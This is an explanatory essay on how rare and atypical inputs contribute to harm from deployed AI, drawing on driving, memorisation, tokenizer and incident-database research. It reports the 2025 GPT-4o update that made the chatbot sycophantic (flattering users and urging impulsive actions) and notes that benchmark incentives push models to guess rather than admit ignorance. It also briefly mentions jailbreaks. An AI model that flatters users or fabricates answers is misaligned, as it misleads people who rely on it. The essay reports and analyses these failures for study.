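# Rare and atypical inputs as sources of harm in deployed AI systems, and how to find them

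## What makes an input rare, atypical or unexpected

An input is anything given to an AI system, such as a question to a chatbot, a camera image from a car or a scan of a patient's lung. An input is rare if it belongs to a class that makes up a small share of some population of inputs. It is atypical if its features, or the way they combine, differ from those of most inputs in that population. Both matter for safety because developers test a system mainly on inputs like those they already have, and a system can do well on these but fail badly on others.

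Developers build a machine-learning model by collecting examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The population behind the examples is called the training distribution, which covers both the kinds of input and how often each occurs. Developers keep some examples out of training as a test set, and the score on that set is the usual evidence that the model works. After release, live traffic can be far larger than any test set, and it keeps changing. If 1 in 10,000 questions belongs to a particular class, a test set of 10,000 questions contains one of them on average, while a service that answers 100 million questions a day receives 10,000.

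In language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, random sampling is a second source of surprise. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers, and a harmful answer can be rare even when the question is very common.

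### Rare compared with what

An input is rare only relative to a population, called the reference distribution, so anyone who calls it rare has to name that population. The reference distribution might be the training data, the test set or last month's traffic, and the same input can be rare in one of these and common in another.

An input can be atypical by one standard and common by another, as examples from driving show. For *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), researchers selected 500 images of objects, including traffic cones, that resembled nothing in their training data but appear often on real roads. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out that an earlier taxonomy of difficult driving situations lists the traffic jam as an anomaly. Yet the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler (the car drives itself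 under set conditions, and a human takes over on request) operate only in traffic jams.

Whether an input counts as rare depends heavily on how inputs are grouped into classes, as well as on the choice of reference distribution. A useful count needs classes because almost every long message to a chatbot is unique word for word, so counting exact messages would make nearly everything rare. The same message may belong to both a common class, such as "medical questions", and a rare one, such as "drug doses for a child with kidney disease".

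### Where the terms overlap and where they part

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, put numbers on these ideas, with the training data as the reference. They consider a classifier, a model that sorts each input x into a class y. The atypicality of a class is −log P(y), so the score rises as the class's share falls. The atypicality of an input is

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x | y).

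The input score depends on how probable the input is among the members of the class it fits best, and a lower probability gives a higher score. A textbook picture of a dangerous melanoma gets a low score because it fits its class well, even though the class is rare. An origami hog gets a high score, although ordinary hogs may be plentiful. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also allow the plain density P(x), which doesn't separate inputs by class. Under that formula the melanoma's rarity can raise its score, by up to log 100 (about 4.6) for a class with a 1% share.

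For language models, one way to measure how typical a prompt is uses the probability that the model itself gives to the prompt's text. By this measure, a news item about Delta Air Lines preparing for bankruptcy was among the most typical 1% of prompts, while the example of an atypical prompt was a garbled item that ran a tennis report into a profile of a Houston businessman. Because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, longer prompts tend to score as more atypical whatever they are about, unless the score is corrected for length.

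An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but it need not look odd. Yuksekgonul and colleagues stress that a group can also be atypical within the training distribution. Official definitions of "out-of-distribution" differ in scope. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines out-of-distribution data as data from a different time than the training data, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment. Read literally, that covers everything a deployed system processes, because live traffic always comes after training. The European aviation safety agency's definition, in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is narrower because it requires a different distribution and treats data from another time as only likely to qualify. EASA uses a separate term, "out of sample", for data that were simply absent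 during development.

Large chatbots are trained on so much text that it is hard to establish that any input lies outside the training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain essentially no typos. It then puts a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words, so one can be fairly sure that the typos are new to the model. A chatbot vendor will probably do better to use its test set or recent traffic as the reference, since it can count how often an input appears there.

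"Edge case" is the least settled of the terms. In its most useful sense, it means a situation at or beyond the limits of what the developers designed and tested the system to handle. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention. The paper treats "rare" as relative, since the situation must occur often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. The definition includes novelty to cover things like e-scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared, whether or not they were rare. An atypical input need not be an edge case. For example, a bizarre object in a field far from the road makes no difference to the car. Some dangerous situations are also neither rare nor atypical. A child who may step out from behind parked cars is a known risk that training data can cover, and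 the difficulty is driving slowly enough.

Engineers often say "corner case" for the same thing, though some reserve it for a rare combination of values that are each normal. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, uses the phrase for any input that makes the AI behave unexpectedly or incorrectly. If a corner case is defined as an input on which the system fails, then "corner cases cause failures" is true by definition. Testing whether rare inputs cause a disproportionate share of harm therefore requires determining which inputs are rare without looking at the failures.

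Some alignment researchers have since given "edge" a different meaning. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) place a request at the edge when its objectives conflict, when people with a legitimate stake disagree about the answer, or when the model lacks information it needs to answer responsibly. One of their examples is a security expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. This definition doesn't depend on how often such requests occur, and they may be quite common.

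An adversarial input is one that somebody chose in order to make the system fail. The definition depends on intent, so the input need not be rare or look strange. EASA gives the example of an attacker who projects images onto a runway so that a landing aid reports an object there.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A rare output is one that the system is unlikely to produce for a given input, even an ordinary one. Outputs also have to be grouped into classes of behaviour, such as "recommends an unsafe dose", because any exact 300-word answer is extremely improbable. The probability has to be relative to the input because a chatbot that seldom names an obscure disease overall may nearly always name it in response to one particular description of symptoms.

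Inputs and outputs can therefore be ordinary or rare independently of each other. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Ordinary output for that input | Rare output for that input |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | A user asks how to make garlic oil. The model gives a recipe and says to keep the jar in the fridge. | The same request. One answer in many thousands says to leave the jar on a warm shelf for weeks, where botulism bacteria can grow. |
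| **Rare input** | A user describes an uncommon disease. Nearly every time, the model names the common disease that it resembles. | The same description. Once in many thousands of answers, the model also tells the user to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. |

An "ordinary" output is the one the system normally gives for an input, whether or not it is correct. In the bottom left cell, that output is harmful, so a tester who thinks of the question will see the failure on the first attempt. In the top right cell, every tester thinks of the question, but almost nobody asks it often enough to see the failure. The right-hand column does not apply to a system that always gives the same output for the same input, as many image classifiers do, so all of that system's rare failures come from rare inputs.

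### Five hard cases

If Icelandic makes up one message in 20,000 of a vendor's traffic, a medical question in Icelandic is rare for the vendor but ordinary for the person who typed it. If every Icelandic answer were wrong, the vendor's overall error rate would rise by at most 0.005 percentage points, which is too small to notice on a dashboard. For a clinic in Reykjavik that uses the same model, the right reference distribution is the clinic's own patients, and the error rate there could be close to 100%. Whether the question is also out of distribution depends on how much Icelandic the training data held. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives a switch to a different language as an example of a severe shift that can cause a language model's performance to drop abruptly.

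Whether an input is rare depends on whether one counts messages or conversations, and for a chatbot the conversation is usually the better unit. A filter that inspects messages one at a time will find nothing unusual in a 200-turn conversation made up of ordinary messages. But the model's input at turn 200 is the conversation so far, or as much of it as the model can take in, and a test set of short exchanges contains nothing like it.

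Common features in a new combination raise a similar problem. Rahmani and colleagues describe moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking, which are unremarkable separately but challenging together. If each condition held 10% of the time and they were independent, all four would coincide once in 10,000 moments. But they are not independent, since people brake more in dense traffic, for example, so a developer who multiplies the shares will probably misjudge how often the conditions coincide.

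The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as features are added. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of problem, and counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where things can go wrong. This counts the same six subsystems again for every order they come in. Without the repeats there are about 1.2 billion sets, still far too many to fix one by one. One commenter objects that failures can be numerous without being likely, which seems right. If each set has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing trouble on a given trip, trouble arises on roughly one trip in 800. If the chance is a thousand times smaller, it arises on one trip in 800,000. The author replies that the total frequency of all these rare events is what matters. That is true, but somebody has to measure that frequency,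 because the number of combinations alone doesn't determine it.

An input's past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency in a deliberate attack, because the attackers decide how often to send it. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs) could be absent from the traffic on Monday, then get posted online and be used by thousands of people by Friday. The prompt also doesn't have to look unusual, since an attacker can send an ordinary request repeatedly until the model happens to produce a rare answer.

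The last case is a question about a law that took effect yesterday. If the user names the new law, the name may be new to the model, and the input will look atypical. More often, perhaps, the user just asks how much notice a landlord has to give. People have asked that in the same words for decades, but the correct answer changed overnight. This is usually called concept drift. The link between inputs and correct outputs changes, so the model's learned associations no longer hold, and a detector that looks only at inputs will miss the change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

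The landlord question also exposes a gap in one of the more exact definitions. Schmidt and colleagues call an input a corner case when the input and its correct label together have a probability near zero in the training data. The landlord question fits that definition, but it fits neither of the two main types they describe. In one type, the object and its label are new. In the other, the whole input looks different, as fog does to a system trained in clear weather. The landlord question is familiar, and so is an answer like "sixty days", but the pairing of the two is new.

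### How rare inputs become common

Concept drift is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it is used on. In the other main form, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answers stay the same. This can happen when e-scooters spread, a vendor opens in a new country, or a news event prompts a million people to ask a chatbot a question that nobody had asked the week before. A claim that an input is rare should therefore specify a date as well as a population.

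Developers can also change an input's status. Under the definition Schmidt and colleagues use, data stop being a corner case once they enter the training set, so a team that trains on foggy images has resolved fog as a corner case. This definition is a little too generous, because coverage in the training data makes good performance more likely, but a car trained on foggy images can still drive badly in fog.

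Developers will not always notice when the mix of inputs changes. Aviation engineers describe the conditions under which a component should work, its operational design domain, as a list of parameters with permitted ranges. EASA calls data outside one of those ranges an outlier, which software can catch with a simple check. It uses "novelty" for data that are within every listed range but would fall outside the domain if the list included one more parameter. For example, if a landing aid's list covers only daylight, rain and runway length, and an airport installs a new type of runway light, every reading could stay within range and the check would not raise an alarm.

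## When rare inputs do more than their share of harm

An unusual input that slips past a check matters only if the system then does harm. To compare the harm from rare inputs with the harm from everything else, one can sort a system's inputs into classes and add up the expected harm from each:

H = N × Σ pₖ fₖ sₖ

N is exposure, the number of times people use the system. For each class k of inputs, pₖ is its share of traffic, fₖ is the probability that the system fails on an input from that class, and sₖ is severity, the average harm from one such failure. A class's concentration of harm is its share of total harm divided by its share of traffic. This equals the expected harm of one input in the class, fₖsₖ, divided by the average expected harm per input across all traffic. A class with a concentration of 1 causes harm in proportion to its traffic.

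Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, and we measure every kind of harm in dollars. The system fails on 1% of the 999,000 ordinary requests, and each failure costs $1, for a total of $9,990. It fails on 20% of the other 1,000 requests, which are atypical, for a total of 200 failures. The atypical requests' share of the total harm depends on how much each of those 200 failures costs.

| Cost of one atypical failure | Harm from atypical requests | Share of all harm | Concentration of harm |
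|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100,000 | 91% | 909 |
| $20 | $4,000 | 29% | 286 |
| $1 | $200 | 2% | 20 |

The atypical requests account for a disproportionate share of the harm in every row, even at $1, where a failure on one of them is no worse than any other failure. They account for most of the harm only in the $500 row, though their share would pass half at about $50.

For atypical requests that make up 0.1% of traffic to cause half of the harm, each would have to carry 999 times the expected harm of an ordinary request. If the system failed on every atypical request and 1% of ordinary ones, the difference in failure rates would supply only a factor of 100, so the atypical failures would also have to be about 10 times as severe. If they were only as severe as ordinary failures, the atypical requests would still cause more than their share of the harm, but not most of it.

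The usual argument for prioritizing rare inputs combines four claims: a widely used system is certain to encounter them, models fail on them more often, those failures are more severe, and safeguards are weaker for these inputs. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

### Scale

If a harmful event has probability q on each request, the chance of at least one in N requests is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 1 in 10 million, a test of 10,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of showing the event. A service that answers 100 million requests a day would have ten such events a day on average, and the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from spring 2025, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A situation that applies to one in a million of those users applies to 500 people.

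Scale alone is no reason to put rare inputs first, because N multiplies every class. If traffic doubles, the harm from ordinary requests doubles too, and each class's share of the harm stays the same. But scale does widen the gap between testing and use. In a test of 10,000 requests, the developer of the service in the example would see plenty of ordinary failures and could fix them or decide to live with them. The same test would contain about ten atypical requests, with about two failures among them, which the developer could easily dismiss as noise.

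### Why models fail more often on rare inputs

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, over all the training examples, so a small group of examples has very little weight. If a class makes up 0.1% of examples, going from 0% to 100% accuracy on it raises overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the effect of a 0.11-point gain on all the other examples. If improving on rare inputs means doing worse on common ones, training will favour the common ones. A developer who checks only average accuracy won't notice the failures on rare inputs, as has happened with hidden subgroups of patients in medical images.

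Large models often don't have to make that trade, because they have enough capacity to fit nearly all of their training examples. Their difficulty is that the training data contains very few examples of some kinds of input. An influential paper, *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed against the sky, and assumes that a few subpopulations are common and a long tail is rare. A training set will then contain exactly one example of some subpopulations and none of others.

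A model may be able to get a lone example right only by memorising its label. Feldman measures memorisation as

Pr(correct label when the example is in the training set) − Pr(correct label when it is left out).

Memorising pays off if the example's subpopulation has a share of around 1/n, because inputs like it will turn up again in use. It gains nothing if the example is a freak whose subpopulation is far rarer than that. The algorithm can't tell from one example which case it is in, so it does best to memorise both. Feldman also puts a price on failing to do so:

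expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of lone training examples the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in training. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. That makes τ₁ about 0.47/n. Lone examples make up about 17% of the training set, and a model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%. In this simple setup, that error comes from subpopulations that never appeared in training, where even the best algorithm has to guess.

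The theory predicts that anything that limits memorisation will hurt rare groups most. Differentially private training, for example, restricts how much a model can learn from any single person's data. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of digits in which this kind of training cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%. He also uses the theory to explain other findings that accuracy drops more for less frequent subgroups.

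*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the work that followed, calls it unclear whether the theoretical results generalise to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model beyond their own subpopulations, with new combinations of features. If so, inputs that combine known rare features would be less difficult for the model than they seem.

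*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for language models, about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only the first stage of training, on a large body of text) should give false answers on at least 20% of them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

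More data may not solve this, because *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that in power-law distributions a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once however large the dataset grows. However, the bound covers only base models, and later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so developers who optimise for benchmarks end up with models that guess.

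Under-trained tokens are an extreme case, because the model has seen almost no examples of them. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and sometimes from different text. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched a range of models for such tokens and typically confirmed that between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B use the same tokenizer, which was built from GPT-NeoX's training data. GPT-NeoX had 10 confirmed cases, while OLMo, which was trained on different data, had 178.

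Newer models still have this problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked two of them to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one of these tasks on 17% of tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B on 12%. This is a much looser test than Land and Bartolo's, so the higher figures don't show that the problem has grown. In one example, a model asked about "fort awesome" described an icon library, but when the same question used "fortawesome", it described a game about building forts.

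Developers can try to repair failures like these one at a time, but a repair can cause new failures. One way to repair a bad token is to delete the rule that assembles it, so that the model receives smaller, familiar pieces instead. When Tang and colleagues did this for Llama, they repaired 37% of the bad tokens but broke 10% of the good ones, which left more failing tokens than before. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, also stopped Qwen's tokenizer from assembling "Infrastructure". The researchers' own method replaces a bad token only where it occurs in the input. It repaired an average of 85% of the bad tokens across ten models and broke none of the good ones.

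That worked partly because a vocabulary is a finite list, so one can test every entry. Other inputs have no such list. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that features and subsystems combine in too many ways for anyone to patch the failures as they come up. A commenter replies that the big technology companies built extremely complex software this way. The post's author answers that their software is full of bugs, and that the companies survive because the bugs hardly ever kill anyone. Both points seem right, so whether patching is enough depends on how reliable the system has to be. Counting combinations also overstates the work for a learned model, since one new training example can improve results on its whole subpopulation, an effect that Feldman's theory depends on.

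There is good evidence that models tend to fail more often on rare inputs, but there are many exceptions. A rare input that closely resembles common ones may cause no trouble, and models also fail on some very simple questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time.

### Whether the rare failures are worse

None of these mechanisms makes a failure on a rare input more severe. For example, giving the wrong birthday for a little-known computer scientist or a confused answer about an icon library does almost no harm. Most rare inputs are probably about as harmless.

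The argument that rare inputs cause more severe harm rests on emergencies being uncommon. Few users are in crisis at any given moment, and few seconds of driving come just before a possible collision. The argument requires only that some rare classes of input be extremely dangerous, even if rare inputs are not dangerous on average. A developer who wants to reduce harm should therefore first identify high-stakes inputs and then check which of them are rare. Starting with whatever looks strange would mean spending a lot of time on harmless inputs.

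Severity can also vary so much that a few events account for much of the total harm. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. Its monthly claims reach about $5 million once a year and about $25 million once a decade. In general, claims of around $N million come once every N^1.5 months. The post concludes that the expected loss is infinite and that preventing the smaller disasters as they come up won't help.

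The post's conclusion seems stronger than the numbers in its example support. Suppose that claims of at least $N million come once every N^1.5 months, which fits the yearly and ten-yearly figures. Claims then average $3 million a month, with the worst 1 in 11 months accounting for about 45% of the money and the worst 1 in 125 for 20%. The insurer loses money, but if it prevented every month of claims up to $25 million, the average would fall to $0.6 million and it would be comfortably profitable. With a heavier tail, the post's conclusion would hold, at least until claims reached the combined limits of all the insurer's policies, which one commenter points out is the most it could owe. So whether fixing problems as they come up is enough depends on how heavy the tail is, and for harms from AI that is hard to estimate from a short record.

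### Whether safeguards are weaker there

Developers design filters, tests and human review around the failures they have thought of, so these safeguards probably protect less well against the ones they haven't. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an example from driver-assistance systems, where the main safeguard is a human driver who takes over when the software can't handle a situation. US safety investigators found many crashes in which the system handed over control less than one second before impact, leaving the driver no time to react.

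On the other hand, some of the heaviest protection covers rare inputs. AI companies test specifically for help with biological weapons and for answers about suicide, which are a small part of what people ask about. Safeguards can also fail on large numbers of common cases. In another of Hoffmann's examples, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to take their English exam. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The company declared a result invalid only if two staff members agreed, but they still agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government cancelled visas based on those decisions.

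The claim is more convincing for unforeseen inputs than for rare ones. In the formula, safeguards act by lowering fₖ or sₖ, so failures measured with the safeguards on already reflect any weakness in them. Adding that weakness as a separate factor would count it twice.

### Harm from ordinary inputs

An AI system can do a great deal of harm on ordinary inputs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, reports a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of chatbots' answers about the news had significant errors. The chatbots also altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. Newer models may do better, but questions about the news are among the most ordinary a chatbot gets, and errors at a rate near 50% would outweigh many rare failures unless each error did very little harm.

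Ordinary inputs can also lead to severe harm. Hoffmann recounts that in Arkansas, an algorithm that set the hours of home care for people with disabilities mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. It got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Diabetes isn't uncommon among people who need care at home, yet neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look.

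The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a mild fault affecting a huge number of people. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

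The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The safety checks that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

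Scoring a few hundred ordinary conversations for flattery would probably have caught this, without a better search for rare inputs. The total harm could still have been large. If the update did one cent's worth of harm to each of 500 million users, the sum would be $5 million, as much as 10,000 failures at $500 each. The one-cent figure is invented, and OpenAI published no estimate of the harm. The company's concern about mental health suggests that the worst effects may well have fallen on a small number of people who were already fragile. In that case, the severe harm from this common fault was concentrated in a rare class of user.

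Deliberate misuse can be rare because of what the sender intends, even when the text is ordinary. Fraudsters presumably send a small part of all requests and do far more than their share of the harm. But a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks the same whoever sends it, so a detector that looks for atypical text won't find the fraudulent ones.

### What incident databases show

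Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news, and might show how much of it comes from ordinary use, misuse and unusual situations. Hoffmann drew a random sample of 200 incidents from the best known, the AI Incident Database, and linked 89 to AI failures, which she defines broadly to include errors, malfunctions and bias. In another 48, somebody had used AI to do harm, but she couldn't tell whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built for the purpose. She concludes that most incidents are unintentional.

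MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, gives a different impression. It labels 51% of incidents as intentional, and attributes 35% to malicious actors and 22% to failures and limitations of AI systems. For 2025 alone, the malicious share is 57%. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A language model assigned these labels, and the validation study in MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared them with human judgements on 10 incidents, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

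The mix of incidents also depends on a dataset's sources. In the tracker, very few of the recent malicious incidents are cyberattacks. *RiskNet* (2026), a separate dataset built from news stories, classifies 18% of incidents as cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and 12% as fraud or scams. Its largest category, at 20%, is lack of capability or robustness.

None of these categories separates failures on rare inputs from failures on common ones. An "AI failure" can be a car confused by a strange road scene or the Arkansas algorithm repeating the same mistake about diabetes. To tell them apart, someone would have to record what the input was and how common such inputs are in that system's traffic. News stories seldom include the input, and usually only the company knows how common it is.

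Reporting bias makes the counts even harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that databases built from the news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. That probably exaggerates the role of rare and shocking failures compared with something like a sycophantic update. But news coverage also misses some rare failures, since one that affects a single Icelandic speaker in private is unlikely to reach a newspaper. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

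Companies' own reports do little to fill the gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to the responsible companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. A count based on these filings would miss almost all diffuse harm.

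Even a complete list of incidents would not measure harm, because one entry can cover one person or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, mainly because a few entries summarised many conversations. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold. Calculating a rate would require an estimate of how many such conversations took place each year.

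## People in crisis and other unusual conversations with chatbots

Incident databases lack traffic counts, but the companies that run chatbots have them, and OpenAI and Anthropic (which develops the chatbot Claude) have both published some. These figures are easy to misread because people often confuse three quantities: how often users bring an unusual situation to a chatbot, how often the chatbot then answers badly, and how often harm follows.

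Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot in a given week, and that 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are in a crisis. If 5% of those people get a bad answer, that is 500 people. If 1 in 100 of the 500 ends up seriously worse off than they would have been with a good answer, 5 people come to serious harm. A headline could use any of these numbers. A better model lowers the number of people who get bad answers and the number seriously harmed, but not the number in crisis, while a frightening news event can raise all three without any change to the model.

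### A rare question and a small loss

A dispute over an airline ticket is unusual because a tribunal examined the situation, the chatbot's answer and the harm. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

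In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the information its chatbot gave customers. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website over another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular.

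Grieving customers presumably send a small share of the questions that an airline's chatbot gets. The chatbot's answer to Moffatt was plainly wrong, and the tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, but the loss was only about C$650. The airline could have fully repaid even 1,000 customers who had each lost that much, whereas no repayment can undo the worst outcomes of a conversation about suicide.

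### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures on users in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had written detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how it wants the model to respond, and used them to train the model and track its answers before and after release. The table gives OpenAI's estimates, with the test scores converted to show failures.

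| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Undesired answers on a hard test, before and after the update | Fall in undesired answers in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% → 8% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% → 9% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 3% | about 80% |

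The shares of users and messages describe what people brought to ChatGPT, so they include people who got a good answer. Possible psychosis or mania appears in about 1 in 1,400 users but 1 in 10,000 messages, presumably because people in that state also send plenty of other messages. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rows in the table can't be added together because some users show signs of more than one kind of risk.

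OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, and that small differences in method can significantly change the numbers when events are this rare. A detection system that catches a useful share of the real cases will also raise some false alarms. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users who were fine, those users would make up most of a 0.07% estimate. The system almost certainly misses people who never mention their state of mind, too.

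Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a newsletter column, multiplied the percentages by the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. That gave 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. These figures count people who may have been in trouble in October 2025, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. The rates shouldn't be applied to later user numbers, because the mix of users and what they confide in a chatbot can both change. OpenAI cautioned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable.

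OpenAI chose the conversations in its suicide test because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it said that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying the test's 9% failure rate by 1.2 million therefore doesn't show how many people got a bad answer each week. For live traffic, OpenAI gave only the relative change since the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, which would imply very different numbers of people.

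Whether an answer is bad is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI counts an answer as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with the behaviour the company wants, which covers much more than dangerous advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, but any two of them agreed on only 71% to 77% of judgements. Opinions can differ even on an answer that OpenAI presents as a good example. When a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people, the answer praises human connection but ends by asking what makes conversations with the chatbot feel better. Platformer's columnist objected that this invites a user who may be growing dependent to compliment the chatbot.

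The improvement on the hard tests is probably too large for disagreement between graders to explain. It is less certain how much of it carried over to ordinary users, because OpenAI designed the guides, trained the model on them and then used them to score the result.

### What Anthropic measured

OpenAI's prevalence figures describe the user's state. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also covers how the model responded. The researchers studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that let them see summaries without reading anyone's chats.

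Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did after closing the app, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether it was the kind of conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes.

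| Potential for | Example of what counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value-judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the model | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

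A rating can be severe even when the user isn't psychotic. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, someone with generic symptoms worries that they have a rare disease. The rating is "severe" if Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, and "none" if Claude notes that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor.

Anthropic's 1 in 1,300, or 0.076%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of an emergency, however well ChatGPT answered. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's answers could have distorted someone's view of reality, whether or not that person was ill.

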